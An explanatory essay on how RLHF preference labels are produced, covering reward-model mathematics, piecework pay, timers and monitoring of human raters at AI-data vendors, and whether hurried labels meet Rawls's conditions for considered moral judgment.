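# Piecework conditions and the quality of moral judgment in preference labels

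## What a preference label is and where moral judgment enters it

A preference label records which of two answers from an AI model a person judged better. AI companies collect many of these labels and train their models to give answers like the ones people chose. The people who choose are called raters (also "annotators" or "labellers"), and for the best-known models they are paid. Many work under piecework conditions, which means they are paid per item, or receive an hourly wage tied to a time limit or quota for each item.

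Most of the choices concern ordinary things, such as whether an answer is clear or correct, but some are moral. Suppose a user's father is dying, and the user asks a chatbot to help write him a message saying that his estranged son, the user's brother, has forgiven him. The brother has not forgiven him. A rater has to choose between answer A, in which the chatbot drafts the message, and answer B, in which it declines and offers a truthful one instead, perhaps about the user's own feelings for the father.

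### From one choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the training method that uses such choices. Companies use it where nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

A model that already follows instructions produces several answers to a request, and raters compare them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential example at OpenAI. The company hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so some 33,000 requests produced far more comparisons than that. If several raters have judged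 the same pair, the company may combine their verdicts, for instance by majority vote.

The next step is to fit a reward model, which is a second model that predicts which answers raters would prefer. It is usually a language model with its last layer changed so that it puts out a single number, the reward, for a given request and answer. The link between rewards and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

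P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater chooses A over B, and r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is one half. If A's reward is 0.85 higher than B's, e^(−0.85) is about 0.43, and the probability is 1/1.43, or about 70 per cent. The probability depends only on the gap between the rewards, so adding ten to both does not change it.

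Fitting works backwards from the choices. For every label, the training procedure charges the reward model a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the model already scored the chosen answer well above the other and large when it scored the pair the wrong way round. The procedure then adjusts the model to bring the average penalty down. If 100 raters judge the two answers to the dying father's child and 70 choose A, the average penalty for that pair is lowest when the gap is 0.85. (A real reward model shares its parameters across all the pairs it trains on, so it will rarely fit one of them exactly.)

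The same fitted gap of 0.85 can come from moral disagreement or from raters having hardly any opinion. Seventy of 100 raters might be sure that the lie is a kindness while the other 30 are sure that it is a wrong. Or all 100 might be undecided, each choosing A about seven times in ten.

In the last step the company trains the chatbot itself. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, show that in the ideal result of this trade-off, training multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. For a gap of 0.85 and λ = 1, the odds a little more than double. For λ = 0.1 they grow almost five-thousandfold. These values of λ are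 only illustrations, and real training does not reach the ideal point. Still, with a weak penalty, a 70–30 split among raters can produce a chatbot that writes the false message nearly always, rather than seven times in ten.

Small leanings among raters also matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if the share of raters choosing an answer rises from 50 to 53 per cent, the fitted gap rises from 0 to about 0.12. At λ = 0.1, that increase more than triples the odds.

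In a variant called direct preference optimization, companies train the chatbot on the labels without a separate reward model. AI systems also now produce many labels that people once made. But in the November 2026 version of the book, Lambert writes that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though the mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is not public.

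### What the label leaves out

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call a preference label "a situated record of comparative judgment". The datasets available to researchers typically contain the request, the answers and the choice, often with a timestamp and sometimes with a code for the rater. They rarely include how long the rater had been working, when they last took a break, or how heavy their workload was.

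Preference labels usually omit the rater's reasons as well. One rater may choose A after thinking hard about what a dying man is owed, another because B seems preachy, a third because they like A's opening line, and a fourth because the time allowed for the item is nearly up. All four choices are recorded identically, as a preference for A over B.

The record is also only a comparison. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, and both may be bad. A rater might think the right reply would ask whether anyone has told the brother how ill his father is. If neither answer does that, the rater can only choose the less bad one, and the label will look like an endorsement of it.

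Some rating tasks collect more than a choice between A and B. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes one in which participants used a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", and could add a note explaining their choice. The AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale in its early work on RLHF, with room for notes on the conversation. But Anthropic, like developers on other projects, reduced the graded answers to A or B before training the reward model, so a hesitant rater's answer had the same weight as a certain rater's.

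A rater's response time could restore some of the usable information that a bare choice leaves out. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) draws on laboratory work in psychology in which people chose faster when they preferred one option more strongly. *ResponseRank* (2025) applies a related idea to preference labels by inferring the strength of a preference from signals such as response time. Its reward models predicted choices better than models trained on the choices alone.

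It is less clear that timing would help with the moral question. A fast choice may come from a strong preference, but a strong preference can itself be a snap judgment, made without examining the case or weighing reasons. For example, a rater who hates lying may choose B in two seconds. Where a time limit sets the pace, speed may reflect the limit more than anything the rater thinks.

### Moral labels and other labels

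A label has moral content when the choice between the answers depends on harm, honesty, fairness, or whether the model should refuse. Other labels depend on accuracy or style. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) treats whether a medication dose is correct as a question of fact, whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral as one of style, and whether it is offensive to repeat the offensive words in a popular song as one that depends on a community's standards. These categories overlap, since a wrong dose can also kill someone, but a rater can't decide whether to comfort a dying man with a lie by looking up the answer, as they could with a dose.

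In practice, one click often reflects all of this at once. A and B differ in honesty towards the father, kindness to him, and respect for the user's own decision. They also differ in more ordinary ways, since A does what the user asked and may be warmer or better laid out.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, measured such mixtures in seven preference datasets. They used an automatic method to find recurring differences between paired answers, then estimated how strongly each difference was associated with winning or losing, holding length constant. On LMArena, a public site where ordinary users vote between answers, headings, lists and bold type were associated with a win rate 19 points higher, and refusing the request with one 31 points lower. In HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, by contrast, answers that complied with violent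 or illegal requests instead of refusing them won 14 points less often. These are correlations, and the LMArena voters were not paid raters, but the results suggest that layout, a matter of style, and refusal, a moral matter, can both strongly affect the same kind of vote.

If A is a neatly formatted letter and B is a plain paragraph, a vote for A might be a vote for deceiving the father or a vote for the formatting, and nobody can tell which from that one label. With thousands of labels, researchers can partly separate the influences, as Movva and colleagues did, provided the paired answers differ on the point in question. If both answers had contained the lie, the choice between them would carry no information about honesty. A standard reward model does not separate the influences, because it predicts the choice without giving a reason for it.

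Few preference labels are classified as plainly moral. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF by the main human value each expressed. Information seeking accounted for 37 per cent and knowledge for 31 per cent, compared with 5.9 per cent for well-being and peace and 3.1 per cent for justice and rights. In the OpenAI project, only about 1 per cent of the requests used to train the reward model asked for a moral judgment. Both sets of figures probably understate how often morality is involved, because the texts were sorted by their main theme and the requests by what the user asked for. The dying father's child asks for help with a message, so a rater could easily classify the request as writing.

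Companies' instructions to raters limit their choices but don't fully determine them. Ouyang and colleagues told raters evaluating the finished models to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness for most tasks. A much more helpful answer could still rank higher if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task was not in a "high stakes domain" such as therapy or medical advice.

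It is not obvious how a rater should apply this to the father's case. Under the instructions, a truthful answer contains accurate information and does not mislead the user, but here the user knows the truth and the message would mislead the father. The rater also has to decide whether a last message to a parent counts as high stakes, and whether the lie would harm the father or spare him. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to use their best judgment on hard trade-offs. Earlier in the project, while collecting the training labels, they had instead told raters to put helpfulness first, which seems to favour A.

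Their raters agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. That average covers requests of every kind, so it does not show how often they agreed on the moral ones. Coyne suspects that instructions like these leave raters unsure whether to apply the company's standard, the community's or their own.

The question is whether a choice made in this way, by a paid rater with limited time, can count as a considered moral judgment, or whether it is a snap judgment and a new round of labelling would only sample more of the same. On one view, the labels fall short because the work lacks the conditions that the philosopher John Rawls set for considered judgment. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that many labels, especially on values, do not reflect real preferences at all. On a second view, quick judgments are good enough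 for the purpose, even if they are not considered. On a third, raters mainly apply rules the company wrote, which is one of three roles that Coyne distinguishes, and the moral judgment to examine is then the company's.

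## How raters are paid, timed and monitored

AI companies mostly buy their ratings from vendors, outside firms that recruit, pay and manage the raters. A vendor may subcontract the work to another firm, which may subcontract it again. The time a rater has to think about the message to the dying father therefore depends on terms the AI company may not have written.

### From the AI company to the rater

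The Dutch research organisation SOMO looked at 30 such firms. Amazon apparently used 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Some, including Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama, are outsourcing businesses with their own employees or contractors. Others, such as Scale AI and Mercor, run platforms where large numbers of people take on work by the project or task.

Much of the public evidence comes from one vendor, GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that supplies Google with raters in the United States. GlobalLogic employs some of these raters directly and others through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. The staffing firms take a cut, and Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reported that their workers earned only about two-thirds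 of their colleagues' wages.

Some subcontracting chains cross several borders. In WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli describes an American company that subcontracts recruitment to a Chinese platform, which uses a Japanese one, which uses a Spanish one, which finds workers in France. The workers' data then goes back to the United States.

Hiring raters through suppliers lets an AI company disclaim responsibility for their working conditions. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, an investigation for Bloomberg, quotes Google's statement that it "is simply not the employer of any of these workers" and that its suppliers determine pay, hours and tasks. The contractors Alba interviewed had never heard directly from Google about the AI work. They didn't know where the answers they rated came from or where their feedback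 went, and they could reach the company only through a comments box on each task.

A rater checking a date probably doesn't need that information. In the father's case, it might matter whether the chatbot serves the general public or, say, people in grief counselling, but the rater has nobody to ask.

### What a slow item costs the rater

Suppose a vendor pays $0.60 for each comparison. (The job is invented, but the arithmetic is the same at any rate.) What a rater earns in an hour is

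hourly earnings = pay per item × 60 / minutes per item

A rater who spends two minutes on each item completes 30 items an hour and earns $18, while one who reads carefully and spends six minutes on each completes ten and earns $6. For the careful rater to earn $18 an hour, the vendor would have to pay $1.80 an item instead of $0.60.

Raters lose money by taking longer on hard comparisons, even if these are rare and most comparisons are easy enough to judge in two minutes. A rater who spends six minutes on the message to the father and two on every other item could have completed two more items in the extra four minutes. The rater loses $1.20, which is twice what the hard item pays.

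*Incentive Structures*, a customer guide from the vendor Mercor, warns that pay per task leads raters to take shortcuts, speed through instructions and do the minimum that avoids disciplinary action. It also warns that raters will pick shorter and easier items where they can. Mercor charges a percentage on top of hourly pay, so it has a commercial reason to criticize pay per task, but raters paid per task do earn more per hour by working faster. If raters do avoid long items, the hard moral cases will tend to go to those least able or least inclined to skip them.

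Real schemes can be harsher than a flat rate. Outlier, a platform that belongs to Scale AI, pays contractors by the task to write requests, correct answers and rank them. IrpiMedia's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026) describes a study of Outlier's European workers by DiPLab, a research group on platform labour, and the technical collective Reversing.Works. The researchers drew on 35 interviews. Workers told them that a task usually had a limit of around twenty minutes, and that anyone who ran over got half the pay. If such a task paid $6, a rater who finished in twenty minutes would earn $18 an hour. One who spent an extra minute thinking would get $3, or about $8.60 an hour.

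Outlier also releases tasks in batches that several workers see at once, and whoever clicks first gets the task. It does not pay workers while they wait for the next batch. A former worker, whom IrpiMedia calls Clara, said she could not take too long because others would snatch the work. A slow rater therefore risks losing the next task as well as part of the pay for the current one.

Raters sometimes go unpaid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* includes the account of an Outlier worker in India who spent about three days comparing pairs of answers from different AI models and earned about $20 to $30. Outlier then suspended the account for breaching its policy and, the worker said, paid nothing. AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier about the accusations of wage theft, and the company replied without answering the specific questions. This is one person's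 story, but it is one of the few public accounts that clearly concern the comparison of two answers.

Hourly pay without a time limit removes the rater's reason to hurry. A rater on $14.50 an hour gets about $0.48 for a two-minute item and $1.45 for a six-minute one. The buyer pays the difference, and so has a reason to limit the time. Mercor lists a maximum paid time per task among its remedies, but concedes that this will put raters off complex items. With a three-minute cap at $14.50 an hour, no item pays more than about $0.73 and any work after the third minute is unpaid, which makes nominally hourly pay close to piecework.

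A vendor can get a similar result by punishing slow work instead of leaving the extra time unpaid. *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (2023) describes such a system. Stackhouse, who made the statement through the Alphabet Workers Union, had rated Google products for ten years, most recently as an Appen employee on $14.50 an hour. Raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten minutes to check for accuracy. If they took too long, an automated system could lock their accounts, leaving them without paid work until someone dealt with the lockout "days or weeks later". They could hand back tasks they had no time to finish, but handing back too many could also get them locked out.

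The threat of a lockout can matter more to a rater than lost piece rates. A rater on Stackhouse's wage who works 29 hours a week would lose about $420 if locked out for a week. If the rater believes that overrunning on one item carries a one-in-a-hundred risk of that lockout, the risk costs $4.20 on average, or what the rater earns in 17 minutes. The same slow item cost the pieceworker above $1.20. The one-in-a-hundred figure is made up, but raters also have to guess the real risk. Workers told Alba that their employers seemed to grade them in mysterious, automated ways.

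Google disputed that AI automatically flagged raters for exceeding time targets, and said that Appen handled all performance reviews. Appen did not respond. The evidence for lockouts over slow work on Google's products therefore comes mainly from the workers' own accounts. Senator Markey's office (2023) published a letter, dated the same day as Stackhouse's statement, in which eight members of Congress told nine technology companies that some data workers faced lockouts with no appeal to a human. The letter relies on earlier journalism and research, so it adds little independent support. The members also asked the companies whether they had any process for ensuring that workers had enough time to complete tasks accurately.

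### Timers on record

The best-documented short time limit applied to raters working on Google's chatbot Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. Documents that Bloomberg obtained in 2023 set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Some of those raters made as little as $14 an hour.

The same documents suggest that Google partly intended the work to be quick. Raters were to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and the guidelines said they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. Google told Alba that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy.

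Two years later, Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers for a Guardian article of 11 September 2025, which Casilli (2025) reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. One rater said that about six months into the job, the timer for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. The rater then had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate answers of roughly 500 words each, sometimes more, and began to doubt the quality of the work. Another rater, Rachael Sawyer, described having to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. WIRED reported in 2025 that one GlobalLogic project had a five-minute timer.

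How tight these limits are depends on the length of the text. At 250 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, two 500-word answers take four minutes to read. A fifteen-minute timer then leaves eleven minutes for everything else, and a five-minute timer leaves one. A three-minute deadline is too short to read both answers, though the Bard answers may have been shorter, and a rater auditing an answer may have had only one to read.

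Some of the pressure to work quickly came from managers. GlobalLogic at first told Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined in autumn 2024, not to worry about time. Within days, team leaders were asking why a task had taken an hour. Two months later, by Jackson-Artis's account in Bansal's article, a supervisor said to "just get the numbers done".

Google told the Guardian that the ratings are among many data points that help it measure how well its systems work, "but do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, GlobalLogic's raters were testing models, and their choices were not preference labels in the sense that matters for RLHF. Google's statement does not rule out indirect influence, since a company can use test results to decide which version of a model to keep. The raters cannot settle the question because they don't know where their ratings go. Their work at least took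 the same form as preference labelling. One worker described reading a request and two sample answers, then choosing the answer that better fitted the guidelines.

The broadest evidence on American raters comes from AWU-CWA and TechEquity, which surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. They reported a median wage of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they were paid when no tasks were available.

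Many vendors give raters an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of the respondents who worked to such estimates felt the time was often too short to complete the task accurately. Eighty-seven per cent said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for.

The union that ran this survey was trying to organize some of the same workers. It tested the questions on its own members, then distributed them through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The percentages are therefore not reliable estimates for all American raters. The respondents included search raters, content writers and content moderators as well as people who compare chatbot answers. Still, the survey shows that many more workers have complaints about time than the handful who have spoken to journalists.

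### Monitoring

A vendor that pays by the hour needs a way to check how raters spend their time. Mercor mentions time-tracking software such as Hubstaff and advises customers to monitor each rater's time efficiency and deal with obvious outliers. The congressional letter lists keystroke logs, screenshots and webcam photographs among the monitoring methods of digital labour platforms. *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report by the German development agency GIZ that draws on more than 35 expert interviews, uses the term "algorithmic management" for tools that measure and observe workers as they work, and notes that these tools can also affect workers' pay and workload.

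The most detailed allegations concern Outlier. On 27 October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI with data protection authorities, one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands and two in Austria. The platform has more than 900,000 freelance workers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). The complaints allege that Scale placed trackers on workers' devices, required repeated biometric identity checks, and did not answer workers' requests for their own data (Rijo, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, 2026). The French complaint alleges that one tool logged cursor movements and keyboard input.

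According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said that it discloses its practices and requires consent. It said it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and ensure accurate payments. A spokesperson said that contributors on some projects can choose to switch on a separate tool that records time and screen activity. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when they became public in late October.

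The three grievances are about privacy, not about Scale penalizing slow raters. But according to IrpiMedia, the DiPLab study found that an automated system assigns tasks based on data about workers' performance and behaviour. If that is right, a rater who pauses for four minutes over the father's message has reason to wonder whether the pause will count against them. The study does not establish how much weight the system gives to speed.

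Vendors also check raters' verdicts. Bansal reports that GlobalLogic gives the same cases to other raters, and that raters who disagree meet to resolve the difference. One worker said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli, whom Bansal interviewed, thinks that such collaboration can improve accuracy but that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway the result. This is a problem for moral comparisons, because agreement after the meeting may look like a shared judgment when one rater simply gave in.

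Fraizer reported that GlobalLogic expected its content moderators to be right 97 per cent of the time. Scoring this requires someone to supply the correct answers. If a vendor scored the father's case this way, a rater would do best by guessing the expected answer, whatever they thought of the lie.

### Outsourcing abroad and expert work

Wages are lower in much of the rest of the world. *New Report by AFP* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a news agency's summary of Casilli's research, which found that data labellers were mostly between 18 and 30, lived in low-wage countries and earned little for their level of education. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), a study by researchers and a content moderators' union, traced moderation work to 43 of Africa's 55 countries and identified 17 major firms with mostly North American and European clients.

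In the best-known case, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in January 2023 that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, hired through the outsourcing firm Sama and paid less than $2 an hour. The workers read and labelled violent and abusive material so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT less toxic. The case often comes up in discussions of RLHF, but this was toxicity labelling, in which workers decide whether a text falls into a forbidden category rather than compare answers. It is good evidence about pay and exposure to disturbing material, but provides little evidence about how people choose between two replies to a moral problem.

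Pay for expert raters has risen considerably. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report of October 2026, lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and $120 for a software engineer. Experts now make up 30 per cent of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. As models improve, companies need people who can tell whether a difficult answer in mathematics or chemistry is right.

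Mercor says that many of the leading laboratories it works with pay by the hour, and it argues that saving a tenth on the price of each item is not worth the risk of having to retrain a model because the data was bad. A lawyer on $400 an hour who spends six minutes on a comparison costs the customer $40. Unlike pieceworkers, raters paid this way don't lose income by taking longer on each item, at least as long as the customer sets no cap.

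These rates are not typical, even of educated raters. Most of the Outlier workers in the DiPLab study had university degrees. Recruitment advertisements had promised them as much as $30 to $40 an hour, but their average income was around €1,200 a month, about 30 per cent below the cost of living. At GlobalLogic, "super raters", many of whom had master's degrees or doctorates, started at about $21 an hour in 2025, compared with $16 for generalists.

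A high rate also doesn't mean that a company is paying for moral thought, since companies recruit physicists and programmers to judge whether answers are correct. A civil rights attorney might well compare answers about discrimination, where legal knowledge and moral judgment are hard to separate, but nobody has published how many moral comparisons go to such specialists and how many go to generalists paid $15 an hour.

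### How little is public about moral comparisons

Nearly all of this testimony concerns checking facts or labelling harmful content. Stackhouse's ten minutes is the time needed to verify accuracy. Jackson-Artis worried about entering details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer without medical training. Sawyer eventually did nothing but flag violent and sexual material. Confidentiality agreements probably keep much more testimony from becoming public, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity complain that such agreements stop workers from speaking out.

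One of the raters Alba describes had to compare two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care. The subject is morally charged, but the criteria were helpfulness and relevance. One of Bansal's interviewees at GlobalLogic sometimes received "sensitivity tasks", with requests such as "when is corruption good?" or a question about the benefits of conscripting child soldiers. Neither article gives the time allowed for these tasks or the time the raters spent on them.

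Complaints about fact-checking may not apply to moral comparisons, which can take less time because there is often nothing to look up. If the two replies to the dying father's child are 150 words each, a rater can read both in a little over a minute, so even a three-minute limit leaves more than a minute and a half to think. Experiments are needed to determine whether that is enough time and whether haste changes the verdict at all.

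Raters also find it harder to notice that they have rushed a moral judgment than a factual check. A rater who runs out of time before checking a citation knows the check is missing, but one who picks answer A on a moral question after forty seconds has completed the task as set and has no skipped step to report to a journalist or a union. The shortage of complaints about moral items is therefore weak evidence that raters had enough time for them.

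## The view that these labels are not considered moral judgments

To tell whether someone rushed a moral judgment, one needs some idea of how to make it properly. The philosopher John Rawls gave a detailed account in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), which sets seven conditions that a judgment must meet to count as "considered". A label made under a timer falls short of them in several ways, some of which a critic of piecework would not expect.

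### Who counts as a competent judge

Rawls wanted a reasonable procedure for deciding between people's competing interests. He modeled it on inductive logic, in which logicians study how people weigh evidence in daily life and in science and try to state the principles those people use. In ethics, he proposed gathering judgments on particular cases and then looking for principles that would give the same verdicts. An AI company does something similar when it fits a reward model to preference labels, and in both cases the result depends heavily on which judgments are used. The company ends up with numerical parameters, whereas Rawls wanted principles that an ordinary person could understand and apply.

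Rawls began by defining a competent moral judge as someone who has at least normal intelligence, knows what an average person knows about the world, and knows the particular facts of the case. Such a judge looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to reconsider, tries to allow for their own biases, and can imagine each of the conflicting interests as if it were their own.

He deliberately did not define competence by a person's verdicts, race or social class. His list does not disqualify a rater who earns $15 an hour, and a rater who has nursed a dying parent may understand what is at stake in the father's case better than most philosophers. The argument against the labels therefore has to rest mainly on the circumstances in which raters judge.

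### The seven conditions

The table applies Rawls's conditions to the choice between answer A, the false message of forgiveness, and answer B, the truthful alternative.

| Rawls's condition | The father's case under a timer |
|---|---|
| 1. The judge faces no penalty for deciding one way rather than the other | Failed if the vendor scores the verdict, otherwise met |
| 2. The judge does not stand to gain personally from the decision | Met as worded, but the rater gains by deciding sooner |
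| 3. The case involves an actual conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary and not especially difficult one | Unclear |
| 4. The judge has inquired carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side | Failed |
| 5. The judge feels certain | Unclear, because the label rarely records it |
| 6. Competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way | Unclear, though a 70–30 split counts against it |
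| 7. The judge does not reach the verdict by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles | Unclear, because it depends on how the rater uses the company's instructions |

Rawls justified the first two conditions by arguing that fear and partiality get in the way of just decisions. A timer does not breach the first condition by itself, because a rater who gets locked out for slow work would be locked out whether they chose A or B.

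Gold labels, the answers that the company or vendor fixes in advance to check raters, do breach it. If the gold label for the father's case is B, a rater who sincerely thinks the lie is a kindness is marked wrong for saying so. Raters usually can't tell which items are checks, so for them the other items carry the same kind of risk. Suppose a vendor scores one item in 20, and a rater who favours A thinks that the expected answer, if there is one, is 80 per cent likely to be B. Choosing A then carries a 4 per cent risk of a recorded error, compared with 1 per cent for choosing B.

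Pay per item does not favor either answer, since the rater earns the same for A as for B. In that respect the rater is better placed than the user, who has a personal interest in comforting the father. But the rater has an interest in stopping early, because further thought costs them money. Rawls meant to exclude judgments in which people have to weigh an interest of their own. A pieceworker does weigh one, but against further thought rather than against the interests of the father or the brother.

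This can still affect which answer wins. A's warmth is obvious on a first reading, but raters may take longer to see that the message attributes words to the brother that he never said, and that he may hear about it at the funeral. If so, raters who stop early will choose A more often than raters who keep thinking. The effect could also go the other way, if most people's first reaction is that lying is wrong. Either way, the same pressure acts on every rater paid by the item, so hiring more of them would not remove it.

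The third condition excludes hypothetical cases. Rawls wanted judgments on familiar problems, which people have had a chance to reflect on. Deathbeds and family quarrels are familiar enough, but the rater often can't tell whether a real user sent the request or another contractor invented it. If a contractor invented it, the case is hypothetical, and strictly speaking no verdict on it could be a considered judgment. This seems to be one of the less important conditions, since a rater might think just as carefully about an invented case.

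The labels most clearly fail the fourth condition. Rawls's reason for it was that without the relevant facts, people can reach a just decision only by chance. The rater doesn't know whether the father has asked about his other son, or whether the brother has refused to forgive him or has simply never been asked. Neither man can give his side. A three-minute limit leaves less time to imagine what they might say, but the rater couldn't ask them even with a whole afternoon.

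A defender of the labels could reply that the rater is deciding how a chatbot should answer such a request, not what this family should do, and that the chatbot doesn't know these facts either. This answers much of the complaint about missing facts, but it also makes the rater's task larger. The rater now has to consider everyone who might send this request, including people whose brother would be grateful for the lie and people whose brother would never forgive it. Doing that carefully takes more time than a tight timer allows.

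The fifth condition concerns how sure the judge feels. Rawls thought it more useful to study judgments that people feel to be correct than ones that seem confused even to those who make them. A forced choice between A and B doesn't show which kind of judgment the rater made. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which the distribution of answers changed greatly once people could say "I don't know", so some forced choices probably come from raters who would rather not have chosen. But a rater who hates lying and picks B in two seconds may feel surer than one who has wavered for ten minutes.

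The sixth condition concerns agreement among many judges, so a single label can't meet or fail it. Rawls gave the example of competent judges of whom a third decide one way, a third decide the other way, and a third don't know, in which case none of their judgments would count as considered. A 70–30 split is less extreme, but two raters picked at random would still agree only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). The 73 per cent agreement among OpenAI's contractors is what one would get if raters split about 84–16 on every item. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that individual raters were systematically inconsistent in two datasets. But Rawls was asking about competent judges in good conditions, and disagreement among hurried raters does not prove that the same people would disagree if they had more time.

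The seventh condition requires judgments to be "intuitive", by which Rawls explicitly did not mean "impulsive". An intuitive judgment may follow a thorough inquiry and reflection on the effects of each decision, and it may even draw on a common-sense rule, such as that people ought to keep promises. Rawls excluded only verdicts that people reach by systematically applying ethical principles. He wanted to use the verdicts to test the principles, and a verdict derived from a principle will agree with it even if the principle is bad.

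This condition creates a problem for raters who work from a rulebook. If the instructions put truthfulness first and a rater picks an answer for that reason, the label only reflects the company's own rule. Such labels are no evidence that truthfulness *should* come first, however many the company buys. A rater told to use their best judgment could meet the condition, but so could one who clicks on the first answer that appeals to them, since that rater applies no principle at all.

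### The shorter test

Rawls later gave a simpler account. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first published in 1971), he describes considered judgments as those made in conditions that rule out the usual excuses for a mistake. The person must be able to get the answer right, have a fair chance to do so, and want to (or at least not want to get it wrong). We can set aside judgments if the person hesitated, was upset or frightened, or stood to gain from the outcome. Rawls no longer requires a real case, a hearing for everyone concerned, or agreement among judges.

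Rawls also compares describing people's sense of justice with describing a native speaker's sense of grammar. Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, connects this with the distinction in linguistics between competence, or what speakers know, and performance, or what they do on a given occasion. A linguist studying the rules of English would not rely on sentences blurted out in a hurry. Similarly, ethics relies on considered judgments because they are the most likely to show people's moral capacities without distortion.

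Most raters can probably judge the father's case, and most presumably want to get it right, although a rater who is guessing the gold label has started to aim at something else. But their working conditions give them little opportunity to judge it well. Suppose the user sends the false message, the brother finds out, and someone asks the rater why they chose A. The rater might say that they had ninety seconds to think, that going over the limit would have cost them half their pay, or that the form made them pick one, all of which are common and reasonable excuses for a mistake.

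The case against the labels is more convincing in this form than as a checklist of seven conditions. It does not depend on the brother getting a hearing or on near-unanimity among raters. It also does not require anyone to accept Rawls's theory of justice because, as he notes, similar criteria pick out considered judgments on any subject. For example, few people would trust an accountant's opinion of a set of books if the accountant had only ninety seconds to look at them.

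### Reflective equilibrium

Even a considered judgment was only a starting point for Rawls. People's judgments can be distorted in good conditions too, so he thought they should compare them with general principles and revise whichever seems less credible on reflection. Reflective equilibrium is the state they reach when the two agree. (Many philosophers also use the term for the process, though Mikhail objects that Rawls defined it as a state of affairs.)

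Suppose a rater has chosen A but also believes that nobody should deceive a dying person about something important to them. The rater might give up A, perhaps after noticing that sympathy for the user had led them to give the father little thought. Or they might keep A and narrow the principle, so that it forbids only deceptions that deprive a person of the chance to act. They could then test the narrower principle on other cases. It still forbids a doctor from hiding a prognosis from a patient with affairs to settle. But it may rule out A after all, because a father who believes his son has forgiven him has no reason to ask for one last conversation.

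Rawls adds that people are especially likely to revise a judgment if they discover something that weakens their confidence in it. A rater might realize, for instance, that they had preferred A because it was better laid out.

Rawls recommends a wide version of this process, in which people consider every plausible principle and the arguments for it, though he doubts that anyone could complete it. In a narrow version, people only look for principles that fit their existing judgments, apart from a few irregularities, which they correct.

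Standard preference training adjusts the reward model to fit the labels, but nobody shows raters the pattern in their choices and asks whether they accept it. A company could, for example, tell a rater that they had accepted comforting lies in most deathbed cases and rejected them in most medical ones, and ask whether they saw a relevant difference. Companies do filter out or give less weight to items on which raters disagree, according to Ghafouri and colleagues, but this changes the dataset without anyone reconsidering a verdict.

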